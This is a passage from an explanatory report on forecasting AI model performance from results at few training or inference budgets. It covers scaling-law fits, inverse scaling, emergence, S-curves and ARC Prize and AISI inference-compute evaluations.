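where $L$ is the loss, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The experiment fixed $A$ and $\alpha$, which govern the effect of model size, at values from past work and estimated the rest separately for each model family. In some cases a single training run in a new family was enough for accurate predictions. For the OLMo family, checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a model with 1 billion parameters predicted the accuracy of one with 7 billion to within 1%. A single run of this kind supplies many levels of training data but only one level of model size, so the borrowed constants carry the whole step from 1 billion parameters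 to 7 billion.

*Sloth* (2024) shares some constants across model families and benchmarks, so results from one family help to fit another. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) considers a developer who has a scaling law for one training dataset and wants to predict results on another. Translating the old law using a few runs on the new dataset can give better predictions than fitting a new law to those runs alone. The paper tests this with eight runs on the ProofPile 2 dataset.

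Borrowing has not solved the problem. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* found that the constants differ between model families, including the rates at which more parameters or data help, and *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) still describes scaling laws as expensive to fit and heavily dependent on manual design. It proposes choosing training runs one at a time, each based on the remaining uncertainty, to predict performance at a target scale. This extends Smith's question about where to place observations, and the answer still depends on having the right family of formulas.

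If the borrowed formula is wrong, more runs can make the forecaster more confident in a wrong forecast. Suppose earlier models all followed a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, but the new model has a ceiling of 62%. Both curves pass through 40% and 60%. The logistic formula predicts 77% at 100 million tokens, while the true score there is just under 62%. With 100 tasks at each budget, the 95% interval around the forecast runs from 58% to 89%, which includes the true score. With 10,000 tasks, it runs from about 76% to 79%, although the forecast is still 15 points too high. Smith wrote in 1918 that values outside the observed range are "in ordinary cases without great value", because only another kind of experiment can show that the formula holds there.

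### The objection from extreme groups

Psychologists have long studied only the two ends of a range, a practice that has drawn many complaints. In 1900 Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. Later researchers often screened people on a trait, kept the top and bottom quarters, and measured the outcome only in those two groups. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the practice.

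They confirm that selecting people from the extremes makes a straight-line effect easier to detect. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, their formula implies that 100 people from the top and bottom quarters are as useful for detecting such an effect as about 186 drawn from the whole range. As with the slope variance above, this is because the selected people lie further from the average.

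Their first complaint is about how researchers report the size of an effect. A correlation measures how closely two variables move together on a scale from −1 to +1, and removing the middle of the range inflates it. By the standard correction formula, a correlation of 0.30 in the whole population becomes about 0.39 when only the top and bottom quarters are kept. The slope stays unbiased, as Preacher (2015) notes in a later summary. Preacher and colleagues suggest that the same problem may affect experiments in which the researcher sets the levels, which include AI comparisons. The share of variation in scores that token budget "explains" therefore depends partly on how far apart the tester set the budgets. Reporting the slope, for example as "20 points per tenfold increase between 1 million and 10 million tokens", avoids the problem.

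The second complaint is that a researcher who studies only the ends assumes the relationship is the same in the middle, and is very unlikely to discover otherwise. Preacher and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use extreme groups when they can't legitimately dismiss a nonlinear relationship. They quote a 1961 paper by Feldt that allows the method "only when the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable."

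That rule is stricter than Gelman's, which accepts two levels even when a bend is possible. The main difference is that Gelman compares the expected errors of two designs under a prior belief that bends are modest, while Preacher and colleagues worry about researchers who will describe the whole range after seeing only its ends. Most of that worry doesn't apply to a tester who reports only the change between two budgets, but it does apply to one who draws a line through the two scores to estimate the score at a third budget.

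Several of the other complaints don't apply to AI. Psychologists who sort people by a noisy questionnaire may put some in the wrong group, while a tester sets the token budget exactly and can give the same model the same tasks at both levels.

The gain in efficiency also depends on choosing the two ends before paying for the measurements. Preacher and colleagues stress that researchers gain no statistical power by measuring everyone and then discarding the middle. A developer who has already tested six model sizes only loses information by leaving out the middle four.

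## Whether capability follows a known curve as training compute grows

A forecaster with results at only two levels of training compute has to take the shape of the curve from somewhere else, usually from earlier models. This is most likely to work for pretraining loss, which measures a language model's error in predicting the next token in a huge body of text during the first stage of training. Researchers have plotted this loss against compute over many orders of magnitude, and it usually falls smoothly, but the two best-known formulas for it give very different forecasts.

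### Loss with and without a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. This is the OpenAI paper behind the corner-to-corner plot described earlier. With $C$ for training compute in FLOP, their fit is a pure power law:

$$L = \left(\frac{2.7 \times 10^{28}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

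$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$P$ is again the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The floor of 1.69 is the estimated loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because ordinary text is partly unpredictable.

A LessWrong post, *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, puts both formulas on one compute axis by letting model size and data each grow roughly as the square root of compute. Its versions give these values:

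| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan, no floor | Hoffmann, floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| $10^{23}$ | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1.48 | 1.85 |
| $10^{27}$ | 1.18 | 1.77 |

The losses predicted by the two formulas almost coincide from $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, but differ by 0.36 at $10^{25}$. Some of the close match is luck, because the two groups used different text and different tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), and Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the tokenizer. The difference in shape is real, though. The Kaplan curve drops below a loss of 1.69 at about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while the other formula stays above 1.69 at any amount of compute.

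Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail eventually. Under the law, the loss of efficiently trained models shrinks as $C^{-0.050}$, but the data those models train on grows so slowly with compute that the lowest loss the data allows shrinks only as $C^{-0.03}$. The two curves therefore cross, and above that point the law predicts a lower loss than the data allows, which is impossible. They estimated that the crossing occurs at a loss of about 1.7 and about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, to within a factor of ten in compute, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. By 2022 DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about two thirds of that compute.

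Suppose a developer measures the Hoffmann values at the two lowest levels, 3.00 and 2.34, and assumes a power law without a floor. The curve through both points has an exponent of 0.054, close to Kaplan's, and gives a loss of 1.42 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, whereas the Hoffmann formula gives 1.85. If the developer instead takes the floor of 1.69 from the Hoffmann formula and fits the other two constants to the same two results, the forecast is also 1.85, so two levels are enough here if the floor is right.

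That is a big condition, because the estimate of the floor has changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a chart and fitted the same formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and an exponent on data of 0.37 instead of 0.28. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, and the published paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A developer who used the 1.82 floor with the two results above would forecast 1.92 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is off by 0.07. Leaving out the floor would make the forecast off by 0.43.

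The wrong constants implied that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows if the exponents on parameters and data are nearly equal. The ratio falls by about 6% per tenfold increase in compute with the corrected exponents, but rises by about 22% with DeepMind's unrounded ones.

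### Does the loss formula extrapolate?

A formula can fit existing runs well and still forecast new ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) tested this on the reconstructed DeepMind data. The formula fitted the whole dataset well, including the largest runs. Li and Maddison then fitted it only to low-compute runs and used it to predict the high-compute ones, with a fiftyfold gap in compute between the largest runs in each group. The predictions got worse, and the errors grew as the gap widened.

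Li and Maddison are promoting a rival formula, so they have a stake in this result. Their formula also accounts for batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update), and it predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. Those tests covered models with up to 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But DeepMind's own paper contains a similar warning. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and final thirds of the points on their frontier (the lowest loss at each compute budget, on logarithmic axes) and got different slopes. They did not include this curvature in their forecasts. A two-level comparison among the smallest models would therefore give a different average slope from one among the largest.

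*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. A developer who has fitted the formula to one training recipe can reasonably use it one step beyond the data. It is much harder to justify applying published constants to a different recipe at thousands of times the compute used to fit them.

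A comparison of two models helped settle one part of the dispute between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Kaplan's group had concluded that the best model size grows about 5.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute, while Hoffmann's group put the growth at about 3.2 times. For a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP, Kaplan's results recommended 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's recommended 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Two models were enough for this test because both groups' results gave a prediction for the same budget.

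### From loss to tasks

Developers mostly care about what a model can do, and task scores are less regular than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models in 2024. They plotted each task's score against the model's loss on held-out text, and called a task predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 tasks (39%) were predictable by this definition.

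| Pattern as the loss improves | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable improvement | 18 | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) |
| No clear trend | 9 | MathQA |
| Improvement with heavy noise | 7 | LogiQA |
| Non-monotone | 6 | Commonsense QA |
| Steady decline (inverse scaling) | 4 | LSAT reading comprehension |
| Sudden improvement (breakthrough) | 2 | PubMed QA |

The study plots scores against loss, so it tests only the second step of a forecast that runs from compute to loss to score. Its negative results still apply to compute if loss falls steadily as compute grows, because scores that drop as loss falls will then also drop as compute grows.

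Some of the patterns depend more on the experiment than on the task. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with a second set of models, tested on ten of the same tasks. Commonsense QA was non-monotone in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. The testing software behind at least some of Gadre's results also had wrong labels for a task called SIQA.

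The 39% figure depends on how straight a plot must be to count as predictable. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, notes that Lourie and colleagues set no numerical threshold and sorted the plots by eye. He gave the same 46 plots to an AI model, OpenAI's o3, using prompts that defined "predictable" in different ways. The post describes a range of 3 to 27 predictable tasks, but the counts in its table are 3, 23, 24 and 30. The counts of 24 and 30 came from two runs of the same prompt.

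The count of 3 deserves little weight. That reading excluded 17 of the 18 tasks that Lourie and colleagues accepted but included two they called noisy, and its labels barely matched any other set of labels. The other three readings put the share of predictable tasks between 50% and 65%. These are still one AI model's judgments, so they show that the definition is loose but not which count is right. Robertson recommends a numerical rule, such as requiring the fitted curve to explain at least 90% of the variation in scores.

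About a third of the tasks, 16 of 46, have no usable curve under any of the readings. These are all four inverse tasks, all nine trendless ones, and three of the six non-monotone ones. A forecaster who assumes without checking that a task scales predictably would be wrong fairly often, even under the most generous definition.

### When the larger model does worse

Inverse scaling is the worst case for a two-level comparison, because the result can have the wrong sign. Three of the four inverse tasks are exam questions from the LSAT and the SAT, and the fourth is elementary mathematics. Anyone who compared a small and a large model from Gadre's set on these tasks would conclude that scale hurts performance, which is correct for those models but might not hold for larger ones. In 2022 Wei and colleagues tested a larger model on tasks where scores had fallen as models grew, and found that some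 of the scores rose again, a pattern called *U-shaped scaling*.

Suppose four models, each ten times the size of the one before, score 50%, 42%, 36% and 61% on a task. Comparing only two of them would not show that scores fell before they rose.

| Pair tested | Average slope per tenfold increase | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and second | −8 points | Scale hurts |
| Second and third | −6 points | Scale hurts |
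| Smallest and third | −7 points | Scale hurts |
| Third and largest | +25 points | Scale helps a lot |
| Second and largest | +9.5 points | Scale helps |
| Smallest and largest | +3.7 points | Scale helps a little |

Every row accurately compares its two models. A tester who followed the usual advice on precision and compared only the smallest and largest models would report a small gain and miss a 14-point drop in between. Someone with only the three smaller models would have good evidence of decline, based on three levels instead of two, but would still wrongly predict the next model's result.

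The sign can also flip when nothing is odd about the task. If a developer makes a model larger but keeps training compute fixed, the larger model has to train on less text. The DeepMind formula with its corrected constants then gives a valley. For a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 278 billion | 2.38 |
| 3 billion | 56 billion | 2.31 |
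| 15 billion | 11 billion | 2.40 |

Comparing the two smaller models suggests that size helps, but comparing the two larger ones suggests that it hurts. The smallest and largest differ in performance by only 0.02, so comparing them suggests that size hardly matters.

DeepMind's real models show the same effect. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion, and DeepMind spent about the same compute on each. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. If size were the only difference between them, quadrupling the parameters would have lowered the score by 7.6 points. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, so comparing it with Gopher shows a large apparent gain from size. Much of Chinchilla's lead comes from training on more than four times as much text as Gopher. This kind of reversal disappears if the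 developer increases model size and data together. Performance on an inverse task gets worse even when the model has become better at predicting text, so more balanced training won't necessarily fix it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found that released base models trained with more compute often scored lower than others trained with less. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. These models come from different developers with different training recipes, so the line between two of them can slope downward even if every developer's own curve rises.

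### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Another challenge to a known curve is *emergence*, in which models score near chance up to some size and much better above it. Comparing two sizes below that point would show no effect from scale. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that emergence can come from how researchers score a task.

Suppose a model's token accuracy, the share of tokens it gets right, rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%. Suppose also that a correct answer is ten tokens long, that the grader accepts only a perfect answer, and that errors are independent. The model's score is then its token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

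| Training compute | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10× | 70% | 2.8% |
| 100× | 80% | 10.7% |
| 1,000× | 90% | 34.9% |

Token accuracy rises linearly with the log of compute, while the score for whole answers stays near zero before it climbs steeply. A log-linear forecast from the two lowest compute levels gives the right token accuracy at 1,000 times the compute. For whole answers, the same method predicts about 7% when the true score is 35%. Both forecasts use the same two models and the same outputs, so whether two levels are enough depends only on the metric.

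The jump in whole-answer accuracy is real even if another metric shows smooth improvement. Someone who needs working code or a correct diagnosis gets little from a model that gets 70% of its tokens right. The smoother metric is useful for forecasting, because a tester can extrapolate token accuracy and convert it into a score for whole answers. The tester needs separate evidence for that conversion, since errors in real answers are rarely independent.

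A better metric doesn't always remove the jump, either. Lourie and colleagues accept that changing the metric sometimes works, but they cite Zhao and colleagues (2025) on breakthroughs that remain "stubbornly emergent." Only two of the 46 tasks in Lourie and colleagues' own collection were breakthroughs, while nine showed no trend. If researchers tested larger models, some of those nine might turn out to be the flat beginning of an S-curve, while others might stay flat. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using results from the flat part alone.

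### S-curves in training compute

Scores have a minimum and a maximum, so an S-curve is a natural candidate for a task that does improve with compute. The best recent support for it comes from Zhang and colleagues. They combined about 5,000 existing model evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering releases from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. They didn't try to predict what a typical model scores. For each amount of pretraining compute they estimated a *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of models stay at or below after all the later stages of training. Their formula is

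$$y = y_0 + \frac{k}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_{10} C)}}, \qquad b \geq 0$$

where $y_0$ is the score at very low compute and $y_0 + k$ is the ceiling. It has four constants, so a forecaster with two results would have to borrow the other two.

Researchers tested the S-curve by dividing models from mid-2022 to March 2025 into four periods. They fitted the curve to one period and checked whether the intended share of models in the next period fell below it. The S-curve missed that share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

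That is good evidence that compute predicts what the best models can achieve, but weaker evidence that the relationship is S-shaped. A crude step function, with one constant score for each range of compute, missed by 2.8 points. On the study's other measure of error, which penalizes each prediction by its distance from the observed score, the step function's error was within 2% of the S-curve's. The test also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid extrapolation. It therefore shows that the boundary is stable over time on many benchmarks, but not whether the curve holds for models larger than those used to fit it.

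On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two points of the target. The clearest exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, where newer models kept exceeding the boundary. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on those problems between the earliest and latest releases in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Model size was the same at both dates, so it can't explain either change. A forecaster who compared a small older model with a large newer one would credit the extra compute with gains that came partly from better methods.

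The boundary also describes a population of models, so a single developer's models may not follow it. Suppose the boundary rises from 50% to 60% between two levels of compute. If an excellent team's small model reaches 50% and an average team's large model reaches 45%, the comparison shows a 5-point decline. To measure the effect of compute, the tester needs models trained with the same recipe, or enough models at each level to estimate the boundary.

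Much of the training after pretraining is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted saturating curves to the compute spent on this stage. Zhang and colleagues count only pretraining compute on their horizontal axis, so a model that improves through more reinforcement learning moves straight up on their chart. "Performance follows an S-curve in training compute" could therefore refer to either relationship unless the tester specifies which compute is on the axis, and the constants from one can't be used for the other.

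### When to borrow a curve

Assuming a known curve shape is most defensible for pretraining loss within one training recipe, using a power law with a floor estimated from many runs of that recipe. Two new runs can then show whether a change to the data or the model has shifted the curve, and can support a reasonable forecast for somewhat larger runs. The assumption is harder to defend at fifty times the compute, where the formula has already predicted poorly on the data that made it well known.

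Over the range of compute that existing models cover, it is fair to assume that the best scores on knowledge benchmarks rise with compute and then level off. For hard mathematics, a forecaster also needs to know when the models were developed, because better methods have greatly raised the best scores achievable with a given amount of compute.

Predicting performance on an individual task requires earlier results on that task. Lourie and colleagues classified 46 tasks, and scores on 10 of them either declined or changed direction with scale, so a task picked at random from that set has about a one in five chance of getting worse somewhere in the range. A plot of earlier models on the same task, with the same format and scoring, can lower that risk considerably. A newly written test of a dangerous capability has no such plot, and an average across older benchmarks is a poor substitute.

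## Whether measured capability bends as the inference budget grows

Curves for inference compute cost much less to measure than curves for training compute, because a tester can run one finished model at as many inference budgets as money allows. Even so, one of the best-known early results came from only two budgets. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model ARC Prize used as its reference point for that year, had scored 5%.

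### Two budgets for o3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, at OpenAI's direction, the test of o3 used either 6 or 1,024 samples per task. It covered 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private tasks meant to catch models that had overfitted to the public ones.

| Task set | Samples per task | Total tokens | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | $26 | 75.7% |
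| Semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 87.5% |
| Public | 6 | 111 million | $167 | 82.8% |
| Public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | $1,900 | 91.5% |

ARC Prize puts the increase in compute at 172-fold. For the semi-private tasks, that gives

$$\frac{87.5 - 75.7}{\log_{10} 172} = \frac{11.8}{2.24} = 5.3 \text{ points per tenfold increase.}$$

Samples, tokens and cost all rose by about the same factor on these tasks, so it hardly matters which one goes on the axis. The choice matters a lot on the public tasks, where the 8.7-point gain works out at 3.9 points per tenfold increase in samples, 4.5 in tokens and 8.2 in listed cost. However, the listed cost of the cheaper public run is probably a mistake. The other three rows match ARC Prize's stated price of $80 per million tokens, at which the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $22 per task, not the listed $167. With that correction, the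 slope against cost is also 4.5.

ARC Prize revised its cost estimates twice as it switched to the prices of other OpenAI models. Each revision multiplies both costs by the same factor, so on a logarithmic cost axis it shifts both points sideways by the same distance and doesn't change the slope between them.

The two results are decent evidence that extra compute helped. If the 100 tasks at each setting were independent, the margin of error on the 11.8-point gain would be about 11 points, and using the same tasks at both settings probably makes it smaller. ARC Prize similarly concluded that performance improves with compute "at least up to this level." But the two results don't show the shape of the curve. A log-linear curve through both points would reach 100% at about $1 million per task, but o3 might equally have reached 87.5% with 50 samples and gained nothing from the rest.

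Toby Ord, who proposed the name "log-x chart" in a 2025 essay, objected to treating the rise from 32% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to 88% for o3 as a measure of how much better o3 was, as many people did. o3's low setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI and ARC Prize had never tested the two models at the same cost, so the chart published with the results could not show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more compute. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, which probably raised its scores by an unknown amount.

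Ord connected each model's points and thought o3 was probably better for its cost, but he considered the evidence weak because o1's curve might flatten before it reached o3's budgets. Testing each model at more budgets would not have fixed this unless some of o1's budgets overlapped with o3's.

### Cheaper scores come from different curves

Ord estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, it would take about five years for o3's high-compute performance to become a thousand times cheaper, roughly the drop needed to match the cost of paying a person. He guessed it would take somewhat less time, but still years.

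Most of that gap closed within one year. In December 2025, ARC Prize announced, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency over o3's high-compute run. It estimates that a person costs about $5 per task, so the model still cost roughly twice as much as a person.

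This can't be movement along o3's curve, because a curve that never falls as spending rises can't be higher at $11.64 than at $4,560. Joining the two points would give a slope of about −1.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, which would wrongly suggest that spending more makes models worse. GPT-5.2 Pro has its own curve. If that curve never falls either, the model would score at least 90.5% at $26, which is at least 15 percentage points above o3's score at that cost.

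It is harder to tell whether newer curves also have a different shape. In a June 2025 update, Ord looked at all of OpenAI's models on the ARC-AGI leaderboard and saw what looked like one S-curve shifting left, with costs about 50 times lower than for the first o1-preview results. Later models might also have had steeper curves or higher ceilings, but each model's range of costs was too narrow to show this.

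Results under the same model name can also come from different models. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that this was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures lowers that score to about 30%, so the change from medium to high effort is either +29 points or −23. ARC Prize published neither 82% nor 30% as an official score. The answered tasks were mostly the easier ones, so 82% is too high, while 30% mainly reflects runs that timed out or failed to respond.

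Better software around a model can also shift its curve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with one harness (the program that passes information between the model and the test) and 99.9% for $19,000 with another. The second harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests, while the first carried forward only the notes the model saved.

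ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. On an easy enough test, scores have little or no room to rise. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both effort levels it tested, High and Max, so the slope between them is zero. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same change in effort raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

### How one long run becomes a curve

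*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied inference budgets much more systematically. AISI ran six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It added existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

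| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Models | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Medical conversations | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
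| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking exercises | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step network attack | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task. In five runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it got only a neutral acknowledgement. It could submit new answers up to 999 times. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, a summary written by the model replaced the older material.

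AISI did not make separate runs for each budget. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be its best score and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The run's credit at budget $t$ is

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < \kappa_i \\ s_i & \text{if } t \geq \kappa_i \end{cases}$$

and the curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all runs. Suppose five runs have a cap of 10 million tokens. One solves its task after 400,000 tokens, another after 2 million, another after 6 million, and two never do. The curve reads 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 10 million.

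This is an efficient way to test many budgets, since each run gives a result at every budget up to the cap. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the gain between two budgets is the share of runs that first succeeded between them. But a run that has reached 1 million tokens on its way to 10 million may differ from one limited to 1 million from the start. A model told it has a small budget might submit a rough answer sooner.

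A cumulative curve can't fall, even when a model abandons a correct answer. In the runs without feedback, AISI also counted only the first or the last answer. This lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because models kept their correct answers. A cumulative curve that never falls therefore isn't evidence against studies in which longer reasoning lowers scores.

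Flat stretches also need careful reading, because some may come from ending runs early. To save money, AISI ended a run when another model judged that three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. When models got no feedback, this rule ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath, so few reached the token cap. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs used their whole budget, and the curves of all six models were still rising at the cap. Models may repeat themselves because they have run out of ideas, in which case the rule loses few correct answers. But some of the stopped runs might have found a solution later.

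### Gains per tenfold increase

AISI compared the score at its token cap with the score at the largest budget that other evaluators typically use. The gap between these two budgets varies widely by benchmark. AISI's cap of 10 million tokens for TerminalBench was only 37% above the usual maximum of about 7.3 million, while its cap for Humanity's Last Exam was 78 times the usual 64,000. The table below therefore converts each gain to an average slope.

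| Benchmark | Range of budgets | Gain in points | Width in tenfold increases | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.87 | 1.89 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.67 | 1.00 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.26 | 0.14 | 9.2 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.32 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.0 |

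TerminalBench's score rose about as fast per tenfold increase in inference budget as FrontierMath's, and faster than the score on Humanity's Last Exam, which gained nine times as many points. Judged by total gain alone, TerminalBench looks almost exhausted, and AISI groups it with SWE-Bench Pro as software benchmarks with "little headroom beyond typical budgets." HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro both gained about 0.3 points, but HealthBench's budget grew 625-fold while SWE-Bench Pro's less than doubled.

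The gain is still the right number for someone deciding whether to raise the TerminalBench cap from 7.3 million to 10 million, since 2.7 million more tokens per run would add about one point. The slope is more useful for judging whether the test stopped too early, but it comes from less than half a doubling of the token budget, which is too little to support a forecast at 100 million tokens.

Narrow ranges also magnify errors. AISI gives the TerminalBench gain as 1.26 ± 0.99 points across models, which converts to about 9 ± 7 points per tenfold increase. FrontierMath's slope is similarly uncertain, at 12 ± 11, and each of its 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points. The order of the top three benchmarks could easily change with other tasks or models. The gap between them and HealthBench is more convincing.

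The slope also depends on the test's rules. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 8.2 points per tenfold increase in inference budget when they were told whether each answer was correct, and 4.4 when they weren't. This feedback prompts a model to keep looking after a wrong answer. It is realistic for code that a user can run, but less so for an open question with no answer key.

The curves for the software benchmarks do seem to bend. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. It doesn't specify whether this means 25 points or a quarter of the earlier score. Final scores were around 66%, so even a gain of a quarter would be about 13 points over that tenfold increase. The slopes near the caps, 9.2 and 1.0, average only about 5, so the curves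 were still rising, but more slowly than before.

### When does a curve count as flat?

AISI needed a rule for deciding which curves had reached a plateau. It used the slope over the last doubling before the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Growth counts as weak if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase. This two-level comparison is a sensible way to describe the end of a curve, but the threshold is very low for the amount of data. It equals 0.3 points per doubling, which is 1.5 solved runs out of 500 with 100 tasks and five runs each. A curve that gains one solved run in the last doubling is therefore classed as a plateau, and a second solved run would be enough to class it as rising.

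| Benchmark | Results per curve | Slope added by one late success | Late successes needed to count as rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 500 runs | 0.7 | 2 |
| TerminalBench | 430 runs | 0.8 | 2 |
| Cyber CTFs | 355 runs | 0.9 | 2 |
| FrontierMath | 60 runs | 5.5 | 1 |
| The Last Ones | 160 steps (5 runs of 32) | 2.1 | 1 |

Chance will often decide such cases. Suppose a model's true slope at the cap is 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the threshold. It should have about three late successes in 500 runs, but if the successes are independent, it will have one or none about 20% of the time, and its curve will count as flat under the rule. A model with a true slope of 0.5 will have two or more about 17% of the time, and its curve will count as rising.

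SWE-Bench Pro is a borderline case. Its average gain above 16 million tokens amounts to about 1.35 late successes per curve. AISI found no clear pattern on this benchmark, where Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. Random variation alone could produce much of that inconsistency.

The results are clearer on benchmarks where nearly all the models show the same pattern. All ten models on the Cyber CTFs and all six on TerminalBench were still above the threshold at the cap, while all six on HealthBench had leveled off before 16,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six models on Humanity's Last Exam leveled off, but only after the usual budget of 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, by contrast, the two oldest models leveled off early and the newer ones mostly kept improving.

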